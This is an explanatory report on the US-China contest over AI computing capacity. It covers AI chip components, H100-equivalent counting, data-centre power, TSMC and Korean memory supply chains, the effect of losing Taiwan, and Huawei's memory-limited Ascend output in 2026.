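# The US-China contest in AI chips, electricity and data centres

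## What AI computing capacity is made of and how it is counted

The United States and China are competing to build computing capacity for artificial intelligence (AI), and they are short of different inputs. American companies and their suppliers in allied countries produce far more and far better AI chips than Chinese companies can make or buy. China generates far more electricity than the United States and adds power plants much faster. *AI chips*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The United States has long queues for grid connections, according to Columbia Business School, while a Chinese state programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing moves clusters of data centres inland, away from the major cities and their strained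 grids.

Commentators often infer that the two advantages roughly cancel out. Checking this requires knowing how much electricity a chip requires in a working data centre, and how total output changes when one input outpaces the other.

### Why compute matters

Compute is the amount of calculation that a set of AI chips can do. Developers need it first to train a model, which means passing a vast amount of text or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) until its predictions improve. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a recent training run for a leading model took around 10²⁶ calculations, which developers spread over hundreds of thousands of chips. AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments, failed approaches and models that they never release as they do on the final training run.

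Running a finished model for its users is called inference. Ostrovsky estimates that one chatbot reply takes about 10¹⁴ calculations, a trillionth of the training run. But ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, and a thousand replies to each of them would take as many calculations as training the model did. AI agents use far more per task than chatbots because they read more, write more and work through more intermediate steps. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A country with little compute therefore has to ration it between training, research and customers.

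### Inside an AI chip

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia adapted a graphics processor to this work. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits called tensor cores. The first of these could multiply two four-by-four tables and add a third in one tick of the chip's clock.

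An AI chip is usually a package of several pieces of silicon. Epoch AI describes the parts in a report on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The logic die does the calculating. Its computing power depends partly on the process node, the generation of chipmaking technology, which determines how densely a manufacturer can pack transistors. It also depends on the die's size, which chipmaking equipment limits to about 850 square millimetres. Stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sit beside the logic die. They hold the model's parameters and feed them to the logic die. The logic die and the memory sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon, whose thousands of short, dense copper connections carry far more data than a circuit board could.

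Advanced packaging joins these parts into one working device, and it has become a way around the size limit. Nvidia's H100, first shipped in 2022, has one logic die and five stacks of HBM, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the American think tank IFP. The later Blackwell generation puts two large logic dies and eight stacks in one package.

A manufacturer needs all of these parts to make a chip. If it has logic dies for a million chips but memory for only 200,000, it can ship 200,000. Economists call the input in shortest supply the binding constraint, because adding more of the other inputs doesn't raise output. Epoch AI judges that HBM is currently the binding constraint on Huawei's production.

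Memory matters for speed as well as supply. According to *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a specification sheet from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and move 3.35 trillion bytes a second out of its memory. It can therefore do about 590 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. But a model that stores each parameter in one byte needs only two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce one token for one user, so the arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users together, so that each byte fetched is used for all of them, but they seldom eliminate it.

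Arithmetic usually limits training, while memory bandwidth (the rate at which data leaves the memory) usually limits inference, according to IFP. When a model reads a prompt (prefill), the chip handles many tokens at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches. When the model writes the answer (decode), it produces one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters again for each one.

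### From the chip to the grid

Developers of leading models need thousands of chips working together. H100s normally go into servers of eight, with fast links between them. Most Blackwell chips go into racks of 72, with one ordinary processor for every two GPUs, according to Epoch AI. Huawei, whose individual chips are weaker, links 384 of them across 16 racks. Data moving between these groups goes through slower network switches, and chips spend more of their time waiting for one another as a training run uses more of them.

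A data centre needs power for more than its GPUs. Epoch AI has estimated how much the other equipment adds at peak operation, largely from Nvidia's specifications for a Blackwell system. A server draws 1.53 times the power of its GPUs. Switches and management computers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses by a further 1.4, so the site draws 2.44 watts for every watt its GPUs use. In a data centre with a peak demand of 1,000 megawatts, the GPUs would take about 410, the rest of the servers 215, other computing equipment 90, and cooling, lighting and losses 285. This last share varies most between sites, since some cooling plants are up to twice as efficient as others.

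The site then needs a power supply. Interconnection is the study, approval and building work that joins a large user, or a new power plant, to the grid. Ostrovsky writes that American AI companies have found interconnection a bottleneck and have turned to generating power on site, typically with gas turbines. Elon Musk's company xAI used on-site generation to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into service in 122 days. Ostrovsky expects that American supply will probably keep up with demand, because electricity costs little compared with the chips that use it. If that is right, the United States is short of grid connections and time more than of electricity.

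### Counting compute

AI chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be informative, so analysts usually convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the standard definition, which divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Only "dense" operations count, which excludes any speed gained by skipping zeros. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and 8-bit operations because the major laboratories now use 8-bit numbers widely.

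The unit measures only arithmetic speed, and Nvidia's H20 shows how much that can matter. Nvidia designed the chip for Chinese customers after the United States tightened its export controls, the rules on what companies may sell abroad, in October 2023. Those rules limit a score that multiplies a chip's operations per second (in trillions) by the number of bits in each number. The H20 scores 2,368, or 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is 15% of the H100's speed. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, therefore converts the roughly 1.5 million H20s that Chinese buyers obtained into only 224,000 H100e. But the H20 has unusually high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference. That judgement fits decode, where bandwidth is the limit, but the H20's slow arithmetic fully limits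 it in training and prefill.

The count also leaves out software, which makes China's capacity look greater than it is. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, is far more mature than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, so Huawei's chips probably deliver less of their rated performance than Nvidia's do. Networking, which determines how well a large group of chips works together, is left out too.

The choice of number format can also change the result. Blackwell chips, unlike the H100, can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less exact. Assuming no exports or smuggling to China, IFP put the American lead in compute produced in 2026 at 21 times when it counted Blackwell chips at their 8-bit speed, and 49 times at their 4-bit speed.

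These errors point in different directions over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years, depending on the number format, while the size and bandwidth of their memory have doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. On that evidence, H100e should increasingly overstate what new chips can do at inference. Epoch AI has since built an index that covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold, so H100e understated the gain for that kind of work.

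ChinaTalk still uses H100-equivalents (H100e) for want of a better unit, which is reasonable if readers treat small differences as noise. In most of Epoch AI's own ranges for chip sales, the high end is about twice the low end. Its totals also count chips delivered to customers, some of which are not yet installed in a data centre.

### Counting power

Power is the rate at which a site uses or produces energy. For large sites it is measured in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. The largest American power plant can produce around 7 GW. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a data centre that draws 1 GW continuously for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

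Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. It multiplies each chip's rated maximum power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to account for everything around the chip. This assumes that every chip runs at full power at once, so actual consumption is lower. Dividing the total by a stock of about 20 million H100e gives roughly 1.5 kilowatts of site capacity per H100e, a little more than the average draw of an American household. The figure per H100e falls as chips improve, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that hardware energy efficiency rises by roughly 40% a year.

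A power plant's nameplate capacity is the most it can produce, and its average output is always lower, much lower for solar and wind. A solar farm with a nameplate capacity of 1 GW that averages a fifth of that would yield 1.75 TWh a year. A data centre with a steady draw of 0.8 GW uses 7 TWh a year, so matching its annual use would take four such farms, plus batteries or other plants to supply power at night. Comparing two countries by the gigawatts they add each year therefore overstates the new supply of whichever builds more solar and wind.

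### Which input sets the total

Chips and power combine in the same way as dies and memory do inside the package. A chip without a powered site computes nothing, and neither does a powered site without chips. In symbols:

**usable compute = min(N, P ÷ p) × f × u**

N is the number of chips available. P is powered site capacity, which counts only finished data centres with cooling and a live electricity supply, and p is the site power each chip needs, including overheads. The number of chips that can run is the smaller of N and P ÷ p. Performance per chip, f, is measured in H100e. Utilisation, u, is the share of that peak performance the chips achieve in practice, which depends on bandwidth, networking and software. An H20 used to generate answers has a low f but a high u.

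The two countries below are invented.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips available (N) | 1 million | 4 million |
| Powered site capacity (P) | 5 GW | 5 GW |
| Site power per chip (p) | 2 kW | 2.5 kW |
| Chips the sites could support (P ÷ p) | 2.5 million | 2 million |
| Chips running | 1 million | 2 million |
| Performance per chip (f) | 0.5 H100e | 2.5 H100e |
| Utilisation (u) | 40% | 40% |
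| Usable compute | 200,000 H100e | 2 million H100e |

Country A is short of chips, so another 5 GW of powered sites would leave its usable compute at 200,000 H100e, while half a million more chips would add 100,000 H100e. Country B is short of powered sites and already has two million chips in warehouses. Another million chips would add no usable compute, but one more gigawatt of sites would let it switch on 400,000 of the stored chips and add 400,000 H100e.

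Country A has power to spare, so it gains from any rise in performance per chip, even if the new chip draws more power. Because Country B's power supply is limited, it gains only if performance rises faster than power draw.

In practice, a country can have both shortages at once, because one company may have idle chips while another has an empty building. The binding constraint can also change within a year or two as factories or power lines open. P covers much less than national generating capacity. Surplus electricity in a distant province does not count towards P until someone has built a data centre and connected it.

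## How the United States and its allies make AI chips

American companies design almost all the AI chips in American data centres, but companies in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the parts. The supply of new chips to the United States therefore depends on how quickly a few foreign manufacturers can expand and whether their factories keep running.

### From design to finished package

A leading Nvidia chip starts as a design in Santa Clara, California. Nvidia's engineers use design software from three main suppliers: Synopsys and Cadence in the United States, and the German-owned Siemens EDA. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs. Recent Nvidia GPUs use manufacturing processes that TSMC tailored to them, such as 4NP, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

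A chip factory, or fab, builds up circuits in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. The finest layers require EUV lithography, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and gets its light sources from a subsidiary in California. Fabs also need photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that records each pattern. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes photoresist, chip-design software and advanced chipmaking machines as monopolies of the G7 countries and partners such as Taiwan and South Korea.

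Three companies can make logic dies near the leading edge: TSMC, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. In practice, AI chip designers depend on TSMC. It makes the logic wafers for the four largest American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

Three companies supply high-bandwidth memory. By Rhodium Group's count, South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung hold about 85% of the market and the American company Micron holds the rest. The memory is built in stacks, with ordinary memory dies on top of a base die that manages the flow of data. SK Hynix announced in 2024 that it would use TSMC's process for the base die of HBM4, the generation that goes into Nvidia's newest chips, so some Korean memory now depends on Taiwan too.

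TSMC then joins the logic and memory chips on an interposer, using a packaging method called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). Other companies offer similar methods, but the leading AI chips rely on TSMC's.

The American lead in AI chips depends on companies in allied countries, as spending on components shows. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 memory made up 63% of what the four American designers spent on components, packaging 15% and logic dies about 14%. If the designers buy memory from the three suppliers in proportion to market share, a little over half of the spending goes to South Korean companies and more than a quarter to TSMC. TSMC and the memory makers in turn need American design software, tools and customers.

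### Output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, up from 4.5 million sold in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of about 23 million Nvidia H100s (23 million H100e), or 3.9 H100e per chip. That is more than the roughly 20 million H100e that all the major designers combined had sold by the end of 2025. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

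To make the forecast, Epoch AI took SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers the memory makers devote to HBM, calculated how much usable memory those wafers yield, and assumed that Nvidia gets 52% of it. It then divided Nvidia's memory by the amount in each chip to get the number of chips, and used the expected mix of models, mostly Blackwell Ultra and the newer Rubin, to estimate the compute. The result is sensitive to Nvidia's assumed share, and at 60% the same method would give 6.8 million chips. Epoch AI's figures for past years are more reliable because they start from Nvidia's reported revenue.

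Other counts can look very different because Nvidia has sometimes counted dies and sometimes packages. Rhodium Group reports that Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025. That figure probably counts logic dies. Each package contains two, so the total would be about 3 million packages, which would fit Epoch AI's total for 2025.

Nvidia is only part of the American supply. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with partners such as the American company Broadcom. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts Google's share of the world's AI computing power at roughly a quarter. TPUs are the main reason Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025. Google has also begun to supply TPUs to other AI developers. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports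 that Anthropic committed to up to a million TPUs and that Meta was in talks over a multi-billion-dollar deployment. A million of the current TPUv7 chips would equal a tenth of Nvidia's output in 2026.

Amazon's equivalent is Trainium. Epoch AI is less confident in its estimates for Trainium than for any other American chip, because they rely on indirect evidence and a few analysts. Large Trainium data centres do set a minimum for these estimates. The one that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, appears to hold more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

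Nvidia is assumed to buy 52% of the memory in 2026. If the buyers of the other 48% got as much compute from each gigabyte as Nvidia does, they would add roughly 21 million H100e that year, nearly doubling allied output to 44 million. Chips differ in how much compute they pair with each gigabyte, so the true total could be several million higher or lower. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's share of the memory will fall to 44% in 2027, which would make the other designers even more important.

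Google and Amazon give American AI companies an alternative to Nvidia's chip designs and prices, but all three companies compete for the same Korean memory and the same Taiwanese wafers and packaging.

### What limits output now

Packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four American designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and during 2025 the shortage shifted to memory. By the second half of that year the four designers were using almost all of the world's HBM, according to Epoch AI, which expects memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027.

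AI chip designers are spending more on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), partly because each chip now carries more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200 from two years earlier. Four chip designers' total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and for the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to equip them.

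Nvidia is already adapting its designs to the memory shortage. Epoch AI notes that early reports gave its future Rubin Ultra chip a terabyte of memory, but that Nvidia has since explored versions with as little as 192 gigabytes. Using less memory per chip lets Nvidia ship more chips, which raises the H100e count. The practical gain would be smaller than that count suggests, because a model that no longer fits on one chip has to be split across several, which then spend time exchanging data.

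Packaging capacity is still short, but the shortage is easing. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites the market research firm TrendForce, which expects TSMC's CoWoS capacity to reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and the shortfall to narrow from about 20% to 10% over the year. Each wafer will yield fewer packages as packages get larger. TSMC's largest are now about five times the maximum size of a single logic die, and it is developing versions at nine and 14 times that maximum. By area alone, a wafer has room for at most 16 interposers of the current largest size, but only five of the 14-fold size. TSMC is working on a method that uses panels instead of round wafers, partly to control costs.

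Leading-edge wafers have been easier to get, because AI chips are a small part of that market. Epoch AI found that the four designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment took most of the rest, so an AI company could get more wafers by outbidding a phone maker. Wafers are becoming harder to get as Nvidia moves to TSMC's 3 nm process, which TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) described in April as severely constrained.

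TSMC is adding 3 nm fabs and converting 5 nm equipment, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), which includes a transcript of the company's October 2026 earnings call. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on expansion and equipment in 2026. Before committing to this, TSMC sent staff to check on construction and power supply at American data centres. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the feedback was good. TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors about demand, but it also stands to lose a great deal if its customers can't switch on the chips.

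### The roadmap to 2029

Nvidia's Rubin, which begins shipping in the second half of 2026, can do 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, against 13.5 quadrillion for the B300. Its memory bandwidth rises from 8 to 22 trillion bytes a second. Bandwidth has therefore kept pace with arithmetic in this generation, though it has grown more slowly over the long run. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. If Rubin achieves this in use, a company with a fixed power supply could get several times as much compute from the same site by replacing its Blackwell chips.

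Rubin Ultra was to follow in 2027, but Epoch AI cites reports that its denser racks have been delayed to 2028. Epoch AI expects the next generation, Feynman, to start shipping also in 2028. Feynman will reportedly stack logic dies, which puts more transistors in the same area but makes the chip harder to cool and to manufacture, since a fault in either layer can ruin both. Given the delay to Rubin Ultra, shipping Feynman in large numbers in 2028 looks optimistic.

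Nvidia's Feynman chips are expected to use TSMC's A16 process, a 1.6 nm-class node that delivers power through the back of the die, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. The next node is A14, a 1.4 nm-class process. Epoch AI expected it in 2029, but TSMC said in October that trial production would start in 2027 and volume production in 2028. AI chips don't always use a new node immediately. TSMC has made 2 nm chips in volume since late 2025, but Nvidia is only now moving to 3 nm, so an Nvidia chip on A14 may come well after 2028.

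On these plans, Epoch AI's median estimate is that Nvidia's annual output will approach 100 million H100 equivalents in 2028, about four times the 2026 figure. The forecast assumes that the memory makers expand on schedule, and Rubin Ultra's specifications are still uncertain.

### Taiwan's share of leading-edge production

TSMC has the vast majority of the world's 3 nm manufacturing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. All of its 3 nm and 2 nm fabs now in volume production are in Taiwan, so Taiwan's share of output at these nodes is close to TSMC's. The best-known estimates of Taiwan's share are older and cover all logic capacity below 10 nm. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association put it at 92% in 2019, and their later report put it at 69% in 2022, with South Korea holding the rest. Neither figure describes AI chips well, because American designers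 use TSMC almost exclusively to make them.

TSMC's expansion will slowly spread production beyond Taiwan. It plans to build 13 new advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six plants overseas over the next few years, 张 reports. The first 3 nm wafers from outside Taiwan should come from Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and a Japanese fab should follow in 2028. TSMC is also adding two 3 nm fabs in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, over the same period.

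### Chipmaking on American soil

TSMC chose Phoenix, Arizona, for its first advanced American site in 2020 and has since raised its planned investment there from $12 billion to $265 billion. TSMC lists six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre under its existing plans. In July 2026 it announced more plants, bringing the total to 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

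Only one of TSMC's Arizona fabs makes chips so far. The table combines GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) with the equipment dates in Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). TSMC said on its April 2025 earnings call that Fab 4 would use the same processes as Fab 3.

| TSMC plant in Arizona | Process | Status in late 2026 | Volume production |
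|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | N4 (4 nm class) | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Fab 2 | N3 (3 nm class) | Installing equipment | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Fab 3 | N2 and A16 | Equipment due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fab 4 | N2 and A16 | Site work under way by July | No date |
| Fab 5 | No process announced | Groundbreaking on 4 December | No date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | No date |

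Fab 1 shows that TSMC can reproduce its methods abroad. Its yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, and in October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made there. But costs are higher, and TSMC estimates that its newer overseas fabs will reduce its gross profit margin by almost two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four points in later years.

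Arizona is also well behind Taiwan. TSMC finished the building for Fab 2 in 2025 but needs about two more years to install the equipment and get the line producing reliably. By then, its 3 nm process will be well established in Taiwan, and 2 nm production there will have more than doubled. TSMC also intends to bring A14 to Arizona but has given no date. TrendForce cites Taiwanese reports of four fabs for that node in Taichung, in central Taiwan.

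Intel and Samsung give the United States some leading-edge capacity that doesn't depend on TSMC. Intel opened a fab in Chandler, Arizona, in October 2025 for its 18A process, which is roughly equivalent to TSMC's 2 nm class, and has used it mainly for its own processors. Samsung is building a fab in Taylor, Texas, and signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 that includes making Tesla's AI6 chip there. Neither company makes the main logic dies for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, and moving a design to another manufacturer means redoing much of the engineering.

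Packaging is the larger gap. Intel packages advanced chips in New Mexico, but Nvidia designs its chips around CoWoS. The American packaging company Amkor broke ground on a $7 billion site in Peoria, Arizona, in October 2025 and planned to start production in early 2028. SK Hynix has planned an HBM packaging plant in Indiana for 2028. Until such plants open, Blackwell dies made in Phoenix have to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging.

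### How much output would survive the loss of Taiwan

If all production in Taiwan stopped at the end of 2026, most memory production would continue, because SK Hynix and Samsung make their HBM in South Korea. SK Hynix would lose its source of HBM4 base dies, but could still make the older HBM3E that Blackwell uses.

A surprising amount of logic chip production could survive as well. TSMC originally planned for Fab 1 to make 20,000 wafers a month. A wafer holds about 60 dies of Blackwell's size, so if two-thirds of them worked, it would supply enough for 20 Blackwell chips, which use two dies each. If Apple and every other customer gave up their share of the fab, it could supply dies for 4.8 million Blackwell chips a year. At about 2.3 H100e each, that is 11 million H100e, or nearly half of Nvidia's 2026 output.

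But those dies are useless without packaging. There is no public figure for how much CoWoS-type packaging could move to plants outside Taiwan at short notice. If those plants could package 5% as many chips as Nvidia now produces, they would turn out about 300,000 Blackwells a year, or 700,000 H100e, which is about 3% of Nvidia's current output. A range of zero to 5% for the first year seems reasonable. The same shortage would stop most production of TPUs and Trainium.

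The United States would keep its existing chips, which generally last several years, so its stock of compute would stop growing well before it shrank. Recovery would depend mainly on how quickly Intel, Samsung and Amkor could adapt their packaging lines, and on whether TSMC's Arizona fabs could run without spare parts and engineers from Taiwan.

The position should improve by 2029 if the Arizona plants open on time. A tenth of the world's advanced packaging would then be outside Taiwan, so roughly a tenth of chip output could survive. Most of those chips would be 3 nm and 4 nm designs, so the surviving share of compute would be below a tenth unless Fab 3 had also begun making A16 wafers.

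## How China makes AI chips and what limits its output

China has to make its AI chips without EUV machines, TSMC's factories or the latest Korean memory, because American and allied export controls block its access to all three. Huawei designs the leading Chinese chips, the Ascend line. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, makes logic dies for them, and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest memory maker, has begun to supply HBM. Memory limits Huawei's output in 2026, and by 2028 the low performance of each chip should hold the company back almost as much.

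### Printing fine circuits without EUV

A fab prints each layer of a circuit by shining light through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with photoresist. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. SMIC's best machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres, while EUV machines use 13.5. A single DUV exposure can't print parallel lines much closer than about 76 nanometres apart, measured centre to centre. The finest wires in a 7 nm-class chip are about 40 nanometres apart, and in a 5 nm-class chip about 30.

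SMIC gets past this limit by printing the same layer several times, a technique called multipatterning. In the simplest version, engineers split one dense pattern between two or more masks, each with lines far enough apart for DUV light to print. The fab exposes and etches the first set of lines, coats the wafer again and prints the second set in the gaps. In another method, the fab deposits a thin film on the sides of widely spaced ridges and then removes the ridges, leaving two narrow walls in place of each one. Doing this twice turns one line into four, and further exposures cut the lines to length.

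The extra passes reduce throughput. A printing machine that exposes a layer three times processes a third as many wafers, and each pass also uses time on the machines that coat, etch, clean and inspect. The extra passes also lower yield, because each pattern must align with the last to within a few nanometres. A small misalignment can break a wire or join it to its neighbour. If each extra step spoiled 1% of the dies, 30 extra steps would spoil about a quarter of them.

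SMIC can sustain these costs if someone else covers them. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) judged that ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV machine that China could still import, is fully capable of making 7 nm-class logic chips. They thought it could probably make more advanced chips if the manufacturer ignored the losses in throughput and yield, or the state covered them.

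Epoch AI expects SMIC to make nothing more advanced than 5 nm-class chips before the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase density by only about 20%. TSMC is improving too, so Epoch AI expects it to keep a roughly twofold lead in density through 2030.

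### What defects do to large dies

AI chips suffer more from a poor process than phone chips do, because their dies are larger. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies that escape them is:

**Y = exp(−A × D)**

In the formula Y = exp(−A × D), Y is the yield, A is the die area and D is the number of defects per unit area. Epoch AI applies this to a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor with an assumed yield of 70%, which gives 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, an 800-square-millimetre die, close to the largest the equipment can print, has a yield of exp(−8 × 0.26), or about 12%. The large die takes up almost six times the area and is about one-sixth as likely to work, so a wafer produces roughly 30 times as many good phone chips as good large AI dies.

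This explains why Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has smaller logic dies than its predecessor, the 910C. The 910C had two, each about 665 square millimetres. Many of those dies came from TSMC, which made almost three million of them for Huawei before the route closed. The 950 relies much more on SMIC, and Huawei cut its dies to about 400 square millimetres. At the defect density above, this raises the yield from 18% to 35%. Smaller dies also waste less of the wafer's edge, so one wafer supplies enough good dies for about 25 Ascend 950s, compared with seven 910Cs.

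SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and designers can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed that 30% of dies and 75% of packages work in a generous case, and 10% and 50% in a pessimistic one. The 35% above is therefore somewhat optimistic.

The 950's smaller dies reduce its performance. It does one quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as the H100 and fewer than the 910C at a comparable rating. McGuire sees the drop as a possible sign that Chinese fabs are struggling to make powerful chips in volume. Epoch AI attributes it to Huawei giving up some speed to get more chips from each wafer. Both explanations imply that the 910C's performance depended partly on TSMC.

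### Where the memory comes from in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's chip output by adding up how many chips each of the company's memory sources could supply memory for, because memory is the scarcest part.

The largest group of chips, Huawei's Ascend 950PR, does not use HBM. Its 128 gigabytes of memory are probably a form of LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. The memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes a second, half that of the 910C, so Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill, which depends less on bandwidth than decode does. Epoch AI bases its count on a reported plan to ship 750,000 of them.

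The second source is the stockpile of foreign HBM that Chinese companies bought before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them and subtracts what the company used in late 2024 and 2025. That leaves enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. HBM smuggled during 2025 reduced how much of the stockpile Huawei used, which raises the figure to 430,000.

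New HBM goes into the Ascend 950DT, a version of the 950 for decode and training with a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC, can supply enough HBM for 240,000 of these chips in 2026, and that smuggling adds enough for another 80,000.

The table multiplies the number of each chip by its performance in H100 equivalents (H100e). An Ascend 950 equals 0.505 H100e. Epoch AI normally makes this conversion using FP8, an 8-bit format, but the 910C has no built-in support for it, so Epoch AI compares that chip with the H100 at 16 bits. The table uses 0.79 H100e for the 910C, the value that makes the rows add up to Epoch AI's published total.

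| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1.5 million** | | **880,000** |

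Huawei's total of 880,000 H100e is 3.8% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. At the upper end of the uncertainty range, the share is 6%. Chips that use Chinese HBM provide only 121,000 H100e, about 0.5% of Nvidia's expected output.

The smuggling figure is the least reliable in the table, and Epoch AI calls it speculative, but it is also the smallest. The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips.

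Sales news also suggests a shortage, especially of the 950DT. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of them in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That would be half of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole year. Huawei recently raised the chip's price by 60% and told customers that components were scarce. It has also shelved plans to sell AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeds supply, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

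### CXMT's move into high-bandwidth memory

CXMT is already a large producer of ordinary memory. Patel and colleagues put its capacity at over 250,000 wafers a month in September 2025. To turn such wafers into HBM, a manufacturer must also etch thousands of vertical holes through each die, fill them with copper and grind the wafers thin. It then bonds the dies into stacks of eight or more, and a single bad die or joint can ruin a stack.

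At the end of 2025 CXMT devoted only about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM. SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Export controls have made the expansion harder but have not prevented it. CXMT stockpiled tools in 2024, and Patel and colleagues reported that it could still buy advanced equipment for making the vertical holes from Japanese suppliers. The controls restrict the best bonding machines, but older ones can do the job more slowly at little extra cost. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are also developing the stacking process.

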